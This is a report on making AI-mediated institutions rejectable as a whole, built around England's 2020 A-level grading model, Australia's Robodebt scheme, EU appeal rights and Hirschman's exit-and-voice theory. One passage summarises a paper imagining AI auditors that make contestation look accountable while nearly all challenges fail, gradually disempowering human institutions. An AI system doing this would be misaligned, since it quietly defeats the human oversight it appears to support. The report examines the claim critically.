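# Designing AI-mediated institutions that people can reject as a whole

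## Appealing a decision and rejecting a system

An AI-mediated institution is an organisation in which AI systems make, or substantially shape, decisions about people. Examples include a welfare office that sets benefit levels with a model and an employer that screens job applicants with software. The people it decides about are its decision subjects, whether or not they use the system themselves. A decision subject who thinks a decision is wrong can usually appeal, which means asking the institution to change that one decision under the rules of the system that produced it. Far fewer decision subjects have a way to end the system itself. Designing institutions that people can reject as a whole means working out who could hold that power, how they would use it, and what would do the system's work afterwards.

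England's handling of school exam results in the summer of 2020 shows how different appealing a decision is from rejecting a system. The government offered students appeals, kept adding to them, and then abandoned the grading system four days after the results came out.

### The A-level grades of 2020

Students in England sit A-levels at about 18, and universities use the grades to decide whom to admit. On 18 March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the regulator of qualifications in England, had to produce grades without exams, and ministers directed it to keep overall results close to those of earlier years.

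For each student in each subject, schools submitted the grade that teachers thought the student would most likely have got (the "centre assessment grade") and the student's rank among everyone taking that subject at the school. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the model then predicted a spread of grades for each school in each subject from the school's past results, adjusted for any change in how well its students had done in earlier exams. It assigned those grades to students in rank order, so in large classes the teachers' grades had no effect. Classes of fewer than 15 students gave too little data for this, so the model put more weight on the teachers' grades. The full statistical method was used for about 71% of schools teaching maths and under 3% of those teaching Latin.

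Ofqual had found the teachers' grades too generous to use as they were. They would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%.

Results came out on Thursday 13 August. Ofqual reported that the model had lowered 35.6% of 718,276 A-level grades by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more, for a total of 39.1%, or about 281,000 grades. The model had left 58.7% where the teachers put them and raised 2.2%.

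This was ordinary statistics, far from a modern AI system, but it belongs here because an automated rule decided what happened to people and they objected to the rule itself. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 43 cases of people challenging AI.

Under Ofqual's *Student guide to appeals and malpractice or maladministration complaints* (2020), students could not appeal their grades themselves, but their school could if the exam board had used the wrong data or communicated a grade incorrectly. The school could also appeal if its past results were a poor guide to its 2020 results, for example because a fire had disrupted one of the earlier years or because it now had a student much more able than its record would predict. Nobody could appeal against the teacher's grade or the ranking, although a student with evidence of discrimination could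 allege malpractice.

Ofqual (2020) had explained that exclusion on 30 June, arguing that nobody was better placed than the teachers to make the judgement, and that moving one student up a ranking moves down others, who would then need their own appeals. The point about rankings is a good one and applies well beyond exams. Wherever a system shares out something scarce by rank, a successful appeal makes someone else lose out, so the operator has a legitimate reason to keep appeals narrow.

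Ministers nevertheless kept widening the grounds for appeal. On 12 August Williamson announced that a student's mock exam result could support an appeal. Ofqual's *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020) defended its model as the fairest approach available and pointed to appeals as the remedy for results that needed another look. The Department for Education (2020) called the package a "triple lock" because a student could accept the calculated grade, appeal using a mock result, or sit an exam in the autumn. Ofqual published rules for the mock appeals on 15 August and took them down within hours (Research Professional News, *Ofqual removed appeals guidance for A level results hours after publishing it*, 2020).

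On Monday 17 August the government and Ofqual dropped the model. In the Department for Education's *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* (2020), Williamson explained that there was "more inconsistency and unfairness than can be reasonably resolved through an appeals process". Taylor (2020), the regulator's chair, apologised in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* for, among other things, the burden that appeals had placed on teachers. Revised grades reached schools on 19 August, according to the Department for Education (2020). Not all of the model's grades were withdrawn, because students kept the model's grade wherever it was higher than their teacher's.

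The reversal raised about 281,000 A-level grades. By 17 November, appeals had changed 1,420 AS and A-level grades, according to Ofqual's *Appeals for GCSE, AS and A level* (2020). After 17 August, most of the people who might have appealed no longer had a reason to, so the two numbers can't be fairly compared. Students had got rid of the model, but they also had less right of appeal than before. Under Ofqual's *Changes to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020), schools could from then on appeal only over administrative errors.

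### Four things a person can challenge

"I want to challenge my grade" could mean several things in August 2020, and the appeals process was built for only some of them.

| Target of the challenge | What a student might have objected to | What an appeal could do |
|---|---|---|
| One output | The exam board used the wrong data for this grade | Correct the grade, if the school agreed to appeal |
| The rule behind it | A school's past results hold down its best student | Win an exception for one school; the rule stayed in force for the rest |
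| The system | This model sets anybody's grades this year | Nothing |
| The use of AI for the purpose | Any model at all sets grades for exams that nobody sat | Nothing |

The difference between objecting to a system and objecting to what it is used for is the easiest to miss. Someone who objects only to the system might accept a better one, but no replacement, however accurate, will satisfy someone who objects to the use.

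Pi and colleagues sort their 43 cases in a similar way, separating challenges to a system's outputs, to its design, and to the context in which an institution applies it. They also include challenges to institutional practices and to physical infrastructure such as data centres. In the Netherlands, for example, people challenged a rule in a childcare benefits system that treated dual and foreign nationality as risk factors. Correcting a single family's file would not have changed that rule. Pi and colleagues also find that people tend to start from a concrete harm, such as one unfair decision, and then widen the complaint to the design and the organisation behind it.

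The best evidence on whether the students of 2020 were rejecting individual grades or the whole system comes from the regulator, though it is a little awkward as evidence. In a statement to the Commons education committee on 2 September, Ofqual (2020) said that it had expected some anomalies, chiefly among bright students at schools with weak records. It estimated that these affected about 0.2% of grades and had designed appeals to catch them. But the model had lowered 39.1% of A-level grades, so nearly all the students whose grades were lowered had no anomaly in Ofqual's sense. Ofqual conceded that the approach had lost public confidence even where it worked exactly as intended, and that "a 'better' algorithm would not have made the outcomes significantly more acceptable". Camden (2020) reported that Taylor told MPs the fundamental mistake was to believe the public would ever accept such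 grades.

If that is right, people objected to using a model at all. Ofqual's reading should be treated with some caution, because a regulator looks better if its task was impossible than if it built a bad model. Ofqual's evidence was that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had also withdrawn their models. But those models were similar to England's, so their failure is weak evidence of how a very different one would have fared. Later events do fit Ofqual's reading. When the pandemic stopped exams again in 2021, Williamson told MPs that the government would trust "teachers rather than algorithms" (Tes, 2021). He had dropped one model in August 2020 and was now ruling out the whole approach, at least for that year.

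People had, in a sense, agreed to all this beforehand. In Ofqual's consultation, 89% of respondents backed the aims of the statistical approach, and the teaching unions supported it. But they had not seen the model at work. Robert Halfon (2020), who chaired the education committee, recounted that its members asked on 7 July for the details to be published immediately, and that Ofqual published them only on results day. Earlier publication might not have helped much. Ofqual itself concluded that people easily believe a policy is fair in general and stop believing it once the policy affects them. This is a fairly strong argument against treating consultation before launch as a substitute for the power to reject the system afterwards.

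### Words for what happened, and where they come from

Repair means changing a system while continuing to use it. The mock-exam appeals were an attempt at repair, because the model would have kept setting grades and students would have had one more way to bypass it. Abandonment means that an organisation itself decides to stop designing, developing or using a system because of its actual or potential harms, as happened on 17 August. Pi and colleagues credit the protesting students with forcing the withdrawal, but the students had no power to order it. If Williamson had refused to withdraw the system, they could only have hoped for a court to intervene.

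The students lacked a stronger option, wholesale rejection. Here the term means a binding collective decision that an institution shall not use a system for a given purpose, whether or not the system's individual outputs are correct. The term is not settled in research. Scholars write about refusal, abandonment, contestation and resistance, and they do not all mean the same thing by these words. Most of the concept comes from three bodies of work.

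The economist Albert Hirschman argued that people can respond to an organisation that lets them down through exit or voice. Exit means leaving the organisation or no longer using its service, and voice means trying to change it from within by complaint, protest or vote. The autumn exams were the closest thing to exit for the class of 2020, but Ofqual admitted that many students could not sit them and still take up their university places, so those students had to rely on voice.

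Research on contestability studies how far the people affected by a system can challenge it and get an answer that may change something. It is especially useful here because it also studies how institutions respond to those challenges. Pi and colleagues document institutions denying harm, citing trade secrets and delaying reforms, so a design that assumes a cooperative operator is probably a bad one.

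Constitutional scholars have long argued over how hard it should be to change a basic rule, who may propose a change, and how many people must agree to it. The same choices arise in deciding how people can stop an AI system. If one unhappy user can stop it, it will never run for long, but people will rarely be able to stop it if doing so requires near-unanimity.

### Refusal

All of this assumes that refusing a system can be a legitimate choice. Much of the policy discussion of technology treats refusal as a problem to solve. On that view, people who don't use a system lack access, skills or trust, and the remedy is to supply what is missing. A smaller body of research disputes this view.

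In medical law and ethics, "informed refusal" means a patient's decision to decline treatment after learning the risks of declining. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin developed the term as a counterpart to informed consent in medicine and research. Consent procedures inform people when seeking their permission, on the expectation that those who understand will agree, but Benjamin asks about those who understand and still decline. Agreement is meaningful only if the institution recognises refusal as a choice and does not punish it.

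James, Hynes and colleagues (2023), in *From access and transparency to refusal*, extend the idea to governments that run services with algorithms. They describe three responses to the harms: giving more people access to the technology, making it transparent, and refusing it. They argue that the first two take for granted that the system should exist and that better management will fix it, while refusal reopens the question of whether it should exist. Their main example is Sidewalk Toronto, a plan by a sister company of Google to build a waterfront district full of sensors. A campaign to "put No on the table" began with about 30 residents and grew to more than a thousand. Privacy was among its concerns, but James and colleagues argue that even a perfectly transparent version would not have been the city that residents wanted. The company withdrew in May 2020 and blamed the economics of the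 pandemic, so it is hard to say how much the campaign achieved.

James and colleagues distinguish refusal, which people do together and often without leaving, from exit, such as privately deleting an account. They also admit that refusal is hardest in the systems where it matters most. Australia's "Robo-debt" scheme calculated welfare overpayments automatically and left recipients to disprove them. Private debt collectors could pursue recipients who ignored a demand, and the government recouped money from former claimants even while their appeals were pending. The scheme was eventually found to be unlawful, but James and colleagues had yet to find widespread collective refusal anywhere in social welfare.

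They would probably dislike a formal procedure for rejecting a system. They write that refusal is no tick box, and they worry that officials could dismiss dissent on the grounds that anyone could "just say no". That worry is fair when a procedure changes nothing. But Robo-debt is evidence against leaving refusal informal, because the people who most needed to refuse were the least able to.

### A working test

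None of these sources gives a test for when the power to reject a system is real. From here on, this report uses its own working test: the power is real if people can reject the system without proving an error in an individual case, their rejection binds the operator, and they still have an alternative they can live with.

The A-level case easily meets the condition about proof, because on 17 August no student had to show that a particular grade was wrong. Robo-debt fails the condition, since each recipient had to successfully challenge their own debt while the scheme continued.

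The A-level case is a much weaker example of binding the operator than its reputation suggests. Williamson could have stopped the model, and so could Ofqual, which has said that it could have rejected his original direction. Neither had to do what students wanted. The promise about 2021 also came from a minister, and a minister could have taken it back.

The alternative existed almost by luck. Exam boards had held more than five million grades from teachers since June, because the model needed the rankings that came with them and Ofqual had collected both together. Pi and colleagues list this ready alternative among the reasons the dispute ended so fast. It had drawbacks, though people could live with them. Ofqual had argued that standardising grades reduced the relative advantage of private schools, and it warned that students applying the following year would be competing with holders of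 the 2020 grades. A benefits office that has replaced its caseworkers with a model has no comparable set of human decisions to use instead.

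## Why successful appeals can leave a system running

Australia's Robodebt scheme had a working appeals process. People took their debts to an independent tribunal, and in more than 400 rulings the tribunal did not accept the scheme's way of calculating them. Each ruling settled only one person's case, so the government kept using the same calculation for everyone else. This happened partly because of what an appeal is designed to do and partly because of how the government behaved when it lost.

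### From notice to remedy

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) sets out the steps of an appeal as companies, universities and others described them to the Australian government. Someone makes a decision, and the person affected learns of it and learns that they can contest it. They get an explanation, which they need to judge whether contesting is worthwhile. They file a request, someone reviews the decision, and they receive a new outcome or a confirmation of the old one. If another level of appeal exists, the process starts again.

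People drop out at every step of an appeal. Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, of US states that used algorithms without telling people that a decision existed or how to appeal it. Phone numbers and email addresses were at one stage deliberately left off Robodebt's letters, according to *Australian Social Services Scandals* (2026) by Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal for almost forty years. Filing an appeal is no easier in the private sector. In a survey of 519 social media users that Lyons and colleagues describe, some platforms offered no review, and many of the 230 people who appealed complained of missing instructions or of never getting an answer.

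Sometimes people have no decision they can legally appeal. Australian tribunals can generally review only completed decisions, and automated systems do much of their harm before a decision is complete. Carney's example is the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises unemployed people for missing appointments or job-search targets. In one quarter it suspended payments to 194,670 people, about 30% of those subject to it, but neither suspensions nor the "demerit points" that lead to heavier penalties count as reviewable decisions. Only about 50 decisions a quarter cut off someone's payments permanently.

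A person who gets through all this and wins may receive a corrected decision, their money back or compensation. For the win to change how the system treats everyone else, someone would also have to take the reason for it to the people who maintain the system's rules. An ordinary appeal doesn't require this. The reviewer checks whether one decision was right on one person's facts, and an operator that corrects that decision has fully complied.

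### Individual rights in European law

The European Union has gone further than most places in writing such rights into law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions that the person consents to or that a contract requires. In those cases, Article 22(3) entitles the person to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Lyons and colleagues note that guidance treats this as an internal review by the organisation that made the decision, and does not specify how to conduct it.

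The article covers only "solely" automated decisions, so an organisation can try to avoid it by putting a human between the model and the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds two rights. Article 86 lets a person ask for an explanation when an organisation has used a high-risk AI system to reach a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. "High-risk" here means a list of uses that includes welfare benefits, hiring and education. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to the national authority that enforces it. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the complainant has no right to a particular result.

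Under the Act as adopted, both articles apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as welfare and hiring. The proposal would keep Article 86's date but postpone the provisions that define which systems are high-risk, so a person who invokes Article 86 before those provisions apply may face an argument about whether it covers any systems yet. In the same package, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed.

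Even with all three articles fully in force, a benefits claimant could only obtain an explanation, obtain a human review and file a complaint with a regulator. Of these, only the complaint, under Article 85, is directed at the system itself, and the claimant has no say in what the regulator does with it.

### What researchers mean by contestability

The Australian consultation that Lyons and colleagues studied shows how readily people interpret "contestability" as "appeal". In 2019 the government proposed eight ethical principles for AI. One would have let people "challenge the use or output of the algorithm". Challenging the use is close to what this report calls rejecting a system. Lyons and colleagues analysed the 65 published submissions that mentioned contesting, appeals, redress or similar terms. Respondents disagreed about whether contestability is valuable in itself or only as a means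 to fairness and accountability. They largely agreed that its purpose is to protect individuals, and most proposed the existing procedures for human decisions: internal review, then an ombudsman, tribunal or court.

A minority of submissions pointed out that one person can rarely detect discrimination from their own case, and asked for class actions, audits and independent oversight. A group from the accounting firm KPMG objected to leaving victims with the whole burden of contesting. Deakin University suggested that challenging the design of an algorithm might require new institutions with a collective role. Most submissions came from universities and companies, though, so they are weak evidence of what people on benefits would want.

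*Contestable AI by Design* (2023), by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, argues for a broader kind of contestability, in which systems stay open to human intervention from early design through daily use. People could request a human review, outsiders would have tools to scrutinise the system, and disputes would be used as information for improving it. Complaints would then reach the people who write the rules. But improving the system does little for someone who objects to using a model at all.

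*Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita, Alfrink and colleagues, 2025) most clearly distinguishes individual contestation, in which a person challenges a decision about themselves, from collective contestation, in which people together challenge the system or the policy behind it. The distinction is based on interviews with 14 European experts in AI policy, law and design, who sorted cards describing ways to explain or contest a system and then discussed a French algorithm that flags welfare claimants for possible fraud. The experts thought individual challenges were less likely to change a system, because the people who bring them mostly want their own problem solved. One said that people affected by a decision fight for their own privacy, which is "very different from fighting for privacy with a big P". The experts thought class actions were more promising but little explored in EU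 law.

They also worried about the volume of requests, and one predicted that institutions that handled contestation properly would be swamped. So far, institutions have received too few requests.

### How many errors appeals correct

Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions, of which 10,000 are wrong. People appeal 5% of the wrong decisions, which is 500, and 80% of those appeals succeed. The appeals correct 400 decisions, and 9,600 wrong ones stand.

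In general, let N be the number of decisions, e the share that are wrong, a the share of wrong decisions that people appeal, and s the share of those appeals that succeed. Then:

- wrong decisions corrected = N × e × a × s
- wrong decisions left standing = N × e × (1 − a × s)

A better tribunal would barely help in the example, because 9,500 wrong decisions would still stand even if every appeal succeeded. Correcting half of the errors at an 80% success rate would require appeals from 62.5% of the people who received a wrong decision.

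The operator can truthfully report that reviewers overturned 0.4% of its decisions, which looks excellent even though 10% of the decisions are wrong.

The invented appeal rate of 5% is high compared with Robodebt's. Carney calculates that one Robodebt debt in 2,000 (0.05%) reached the tribunal. The Royal Commission's tally of rulings, described below, gives a rate nearer 0.07%. Both figures leave out people who complained to the department and stopped there, so they understate how many objected. The survey of social media users gives a far higher rate, 44%, but people who answer a survey about content moderation are probably angrier than most.

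According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the tribunal changed or set aside 22% of the decisions it reviewed from Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, in 2015–16. That success rate cannot be used directly in the formula because it includes appeals against correct decisions. In cases about the method that Robodebt used, the tribunal ruled against the department about 79% of the time, almost exactly the rate in the example.

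This assumes that each win corrects only one case. Suppose each win also had a 1% chance of getting the operator to fix the underlying rule. After 400 wins, the chance of at least one fix would be 1 − 0.99^400, or about 98%, and a fix could also help the other 9,600 people. Even a very weak link between appeals and rules should therefore be enough to get the rule fixed, provided that the chances are independent. In Robodebt they were not independent, because the same department responded to every loss in the same way.

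### Robodebt

Before 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings that benefit recipients had reported with tax records. An officer then reviewed the worst mismatches by hand, often asking the person and their employer for more information. According to Carney, this process raised about 20,000 debts a year. The automated scheme began as a pilot in 2015, moved online in September 2016, and at its peak raised 20,000 debts a week.

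Robodebt could go so fast because it replaced the officer's enquiries with income averaging. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but tax records often gave only a total for a longer period, so the department divided that total evenly across the fortnights. A student might earn $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claim benefits for the other half and truthfully report no income. Averaging spreads the $13,000 over 26 fortnights at $500 each, so the student seems to have hidden $500 in every fortnight on benefits. In an interview for the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), Carney said that the department's own data showed stable earnings for only 7% of recipients.

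Recipients had to explain the mismatch. If they did not reply, or the department was not satisfied with their explanation, the department raised a debt and added a 10% "recovery fee". Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, recounts that in-house lawyers had advised in December 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The government went ahead without changing the law.

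People who disputed a debt first had to go through an internal review. They could then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which had two tiers. The first tier heard cases in private, usually with only the applicant present, and did not publish its decisions. Either side could then take the case to the second tier, where both had to appear and the tribunal usually published its decision.

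In March 2017 Carney, sitting in the first tier, ruled that averaged income could not legally prove a debt. He had asked the department for its legal arguments and invited it to the hearing, but it did not attend. Its written reply left two of his questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. He ruled the same way four more times that year. In September he learned that the government would not renew his appointment, though the Royal Commission later found too little evidence to infer that the government was trying to prevent scrutiny.

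Many others also questioned the use of averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry under the former judge Catherine Holmes, found 431 first-tier decisions that did so between 2016 and 2022. In the University of Sydney interview, Carney put the number at 220. He was counting rulings that the scheme was invalid, which may explain the gap, since only some of the 431 called the debts unlawful. The department appealed none of them to the second tier.

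Another 114 decisions accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, reports that the Royal Commission found these decisions had not considered the legal provisions that might make averaging unlawful. The department still took them as evidence that the tribunal's members disagreed, and used that to justify to itself ignoring the members who had ruled against it.

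Kyrou recounts that the department's lawyers found no error of law in the adverse rulings, so there was nothing to appeal, yet the department kept running the scheme. One recommendation against an appeal, in May 2018, gave a more candid reason, which was that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

The failure came from disorganisation as well as concealment. The head of the department had a legal duty to take account of tribunal decisions, but nobody told the head about them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch said nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is reasonable, but a branch of 400 people could have had a way to pick out the rulings that declared the department's main method unlawful, and the Royal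 Commission found no such system.

Carney made his objections public in a 2018 journal article, which helped prompt the Department of Social Services, the other department involved, to ask outside solicitors for advice. Their draft advice that August concluded that averaging was not permitted, but the department never had it finalised.

The scheme, which had billed about 526,000 people, finally ended because of a case in the Federal Court, where judgments are public and the government could not avoid taking part. The first person to sue did so in February 2019, but by May the government had wiped the debt, leaving the court with nothing to decide. It wiped the second person's debt too, and Carney says that case survived only because the government refused to pay interest on the money it had already taken. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged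 income alone, and the court found the second person's debt invalid.

A class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of many people, dealt with the rest. The government settled it in 2020 and cancelled every debt that relied on averaging, 794,000 by Carney's figure. The Royal Commission then found evidence of what officials had known. That evidence reopened the case and led to a second settlement in 2025, which cost another $548.5 million. In the Federal Court's judgment on that settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) calls the scheme a "fiasco in public administration".

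### Whether appeals protect bad systems

A harsher criticism is that appeals help bad systems survive. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, calls this "legitimacy laundering". Sahoo imagines governments around 2049 that have handed much of their decision-making to AI systems and keep public registers where people can contest decisions. The registers make the arrangement look accountable, so the governments feel entitled to delegate even more. People do not notice that the auditors are also AI systems, or that almost all challenges fail.

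Sahoo gives the idea one paragraph in an appendix and offers no evidence for it. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. In the simulation, human institutions permanently lose the ability to contest AI decisions after about 18 years, and adding contestability registers delays this to about 25. If the registers mainly made the system look more legitimate than it was, the loss should happen sooner.

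The little experimental evidence does not support the claim either. In an online experiment, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several kinds of appeal against social media moderation. People did not think the decisions were fairer with any of these appeals than with no appeal. But this evidence is about people who contest a decision, and a legislator who only hears that an appeals process exists might be easier to reassure.

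Robodebt mostly fits the claim badly, although the department did use the tribunal's mixed record as an excuse to continue. The public was not reassured. The Royal Commission describes heavy criticism by the end of 2016, three years before averaging stopped. The department was also afraid of people seeing the appeals, which would make no sense if visible appeals had been helping it. Robodebt's appeals were private and mostly succeeded, while laundering seems most plausible where appeals are public and nearly always fail.

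Defenders of appeals reply that individual cases produce the evidence for larger challenges and give people standing, the right to bring a case because a decision affects them personally. They are partly right. Carney's rulings led to his article, which led to the legal advice. The 431 decisions became some of the Royal Commission's most damaging evidence. Both Federal Court cases needed someone with a debt to dispute.

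But the evidence stayed out of public view for years while the government issued debts. Carney told The Canberra Times that he was pleased to have lost his tribunal post, because he could speak publicly months sooner. People could also lose their standing to sue, because it depended on the debt and the government could cancel the debt. Cancellation is a good outcome for the person suing, and it would be unreasonable to expect someone on benefits to refuse it for the sake of strangers. An operator can therefore keep settling individual challenges for as long as each settlement costs less than changing the system.

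On this evidence, appeals are worth having and the laundering claim is unproven. Robodebt did its damage because the rules let the operator lose appeals in private and settle cases one at a time, and legislators can change those rules.

### Making a lost appeal count against the system

Australia has tried. In 2024 it replaced the old tribunal with an Administrative Review Tribunal, and Kyrou, a judge who was then president of the old one, describes five changes meant to prevent another Robodebt:

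- The tribunal must publish any decision that involves a significant conclusion of law or has significant implications for government policy.
- Its leaders must look for systemic problems in the cases they receive and report them to ministers and agencies.
- It can compel an agency to attend a hearing.
- A senior panel can take a case that raises a wider issue, and most other members must consider its ruling in similar cases.
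- A revived Administrative Review Council, a body that oversees this area of law, can investigate systemic problems and have its reports put before Parliament.

Kyrou thinks that under these rules the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017 at the latest. A department that lost before the senior panel would, in effect, have to appeal to the Federal Court or change its practice. He acknowledges that the department could still avoid a ruling by offering the applicant a good settlement, but he says the president could alert ministers and the council at the same time, so the issue would still be before them after the case ended.

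In the 2023 interview, Carney thought the government's response to the Royal Commission would guarantee against another Robodebt, but by his December 2025 lecture he was arguing that the reforms serve individuals well and leave systemic errors without an adequate remedy, because the tribunal learns of a problem only if enough people bring it cases. He compares relying on individual appeals to fighting a plague of grasshoppers with a child's popgun. By the time of the lecture, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the federal government, had found that officials were running the Targeted Compliance Framework contrary to law. Carney is probably right about the reforms, because publishing rulings does little when only one debt in 2,000 produces a ruling.

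Agencies also have to want to learn from their losses. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four agencies that together accounted for almost 96% of the tribunal's cases. None had a public strategy for learning from the tribunal's rulings, and they made especially little use of cases they had settled. The Ombudsman recommended quarterly reports to senior executives on trends in rulings and settlements, and pointed to the tax office, which has long run a formal programme of test cases.

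A stricter design would require an operator that loses on a point affecting other people to either appeal to a higher court or stop applying the rule to anyone, within a fixed time. The Federal Court came close to stating this principle in its 2021 class action judgment, which the Ombudsman quotes, when it said the hardship could have been avoided if the government had heeded the tribunal's rulings or appealed them. The duty would have to exclude rulings that depend on one person's facts, or agencies would appeal thousands of cases a year. The operator should also pay both sides' costs of the appeal, because otherwise a person who had won would face a second, more expensive round.

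Most of the Australian reforms still depend on the judgement of the tribunal's president, but the law could instead require an automatic review of the whole system once it had lost, say, ten cases on the same ground. A plain count is crude, because a very large system will reach ten losses even if it is quite accurate. Losses as a share of all decisions would be worse, since that is the misleading 0.4% from the example. A better trigger might combine a minimum number of cases with the share of cases on that ground that the operator lost, which was 79% for averaging. Settlements and cancelled debts should count as losses, so that an operator could not use them to avoid a review.

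Even a good trigger works only if people notice errors, understand them and appeal. An independent auditor could find errors without appeals by checking a random sample of decisions. In a sample of 100 from the invented system, the auditor would expect to find about ten errors, and the chance of finding none would be less than 1 in 30,000. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and usability, but Carney reports that the government's consultation paper on automation did not address the idea.

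All of these designs work by finding decisions that break the rules, but a government can change the rules. For years Centrelink misallocated earnings when a payslip straddled two benefit periods. The tribunal ruled the practice unlawful in August 2024, but that October the Department of Social Services announced that it would review the affected debts under its own reading of the law. The Federal Court then also found the practice unlawful, for different reasons. In 2025 Parliament made the practice lawful retrospectively for 2004 to 2020 and offered those affected up to $600 each. This had a practical justification, because most payslips did not show earnings day by day and nobody could work out what each person was owed. But once the decisions were lawful, an appeal had no error to correct. The same is true of any system that accurately applies a lawful rule, however many people want the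 system removed.

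## When leaving gives people power

A person who has no error to appeal may still be able to leave. Leaving can protect that person, and the threat of leaving can make an operator change the system for everyone, if the operator would rather do that than lose people. Whether the threat works depends on how good the person's alternatives are and how much the operator needs that person. Most people subject to AI decisions lack good alternatives, matter little to the operator, or both.

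### The Nigerian railways

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) grew out of a puzzle about Nigeria's state railway. The railway was losing business to lorries, even for groundnuts carried some 800 miles from the north to the ports, where trains should have had the advantage. It kept performing badly, although economists would expect that much competition to force a railway to improve.

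Hirschman concluded that competition from lorries was part of the reason the railway's service stayed poor. The shippers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained loudest, were the first to switch. The managers then no longer heard their complaints, and losing their business did the managers little harm because the government covered the railway's losses.

Hirschman applied the same reasoning to state schools. When the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, the state school loses the people most likely to fight for improvements, and its managers may prefer having fewer complaints. He thought a lazy monopoly might even welcome a little competition, because competitors take away its most troublesome customers.

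Exit and voice can each discipline an organisation. Exit works when managers feel the loss of revenue and respond to it. But exit can also weaken voice, which works when enough demanding people stay. Hirschman's third term, loyalty, is an attachment that makes people stay and complain when they could have left, which gives voice more time to work.

In an essay first published in 1974 under the same title as his book, Hirschman (1980) thought he had understated the case for voice. A customer who leaves silently gives the provider very little information, and even that is lost when unhappy customers move among equally bad providers, because each provider gains customers as fast as it loses them. The missing information matters most where providers are still learning how to do the job, as he thought they were in childcare and much of health care. Providers of AI decision systems are probably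 still learning too. If a job applicant gives up on one employer because of its screening software and applies to another that uses the same software, neither employer learns anything.

### A game between a person and an operator

Hirschman never said exactly how costly exit had to be before voice took over. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turned his ideas into a game with definite payoffs. Their players are a citizen and a government, but a person and the operator of an AI system fit the same structure. Before the game starts, the operator has taken something of value from the person, such as part of their pay or the right to have a human read their application. Four quantities then decide what happens:

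- E is what the person gets by leaving. Staying and accepting the loss counts as 0, so E is above 0 only if leaving is better than that.
- 1 is the value of what the operator took.
- L is what the operator gains by keeping the person, whether in money, work, data or political support.
- c is what it costs the person to complain.

Both L and c are positive. "Loyalty" in this game means only staying and putting up with the loss, which is not what Hirschman meant.

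The person moves first and can leave, stay silent or complain. If they complain, the operator either gives back what it took or ignores them. If it ignores them, they choose whether to leave or stay.

| What happens | Person gets | Operator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Person leaves at once | E | 1 |
| Person stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + L |
| Person complains, operator gives way | 1 − c | L |
| Person complains in vain, then leaves | E − c | 1 |
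| Person complains in vain, then stays | −c | 1 + L |

Solving the game starts with the last move, when the person decides whether to leave. By then they can't recover what they lost by complaining, so they leave only if E is above 0. A person whose E is above 0 has a credible exit. If the operator expects the person to stay, it gets 1 + L by ignoring the complaint and L by giving way, so it ignores the complaint. If it expects the person to leave, it gets 1 by ignoring the complaint and L by giving way. The operator therefore gives way only if E is above 0 and L is above 1.

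Because the person can work this out in advance, they complain only if they expect to win and winning is at least as good as leaving straight away. Winning is worth 1 − c, so E must be no higher than 1 − c.

For example, a freelance translator's pay might fall after the online platform they work through starts to set pay with a model. Moving to another agency would be slightly better than accepting the cut (E = 0.3), complaining takes some effort (c = 0.2), and the platform badly needs good translators (L = 1.5). A successful complaint is worth 0.8 to the translator, compared with 0.3 for leaving. The platform gives way because it gets 1.5 by doing so and only 1 if it refuses and loses the translator.

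Now suppose every other agency has adopted the same pay model, so no non-AI service remains and leaving would mean giving up the trade. E falls to −0.1. The platform knows the translator will stay, so it would ignore a complaint and get 2.5 rather than give way and get 1.5. Complaining would lower the translator's payoff by 0.2 and change nothing, so the translator stays silent and gets 0. The platform needs the translator as much as before, but the translator has lost all influence over it because the other agencies changed their pay model.

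Suppose instead that the other agencies are still there (E = 0.3), but software can now do most of the translating, so L falls to 0.8. The platform would rather keep the 1 it took than return it to retain someone worth 0.8. A translator who complained first and then left would get 0.1, so the translator leaves at once and gets 0.3. The translator is better off than if trapped, but leaving puts no pressure on the platform, and the pay model stays in use.

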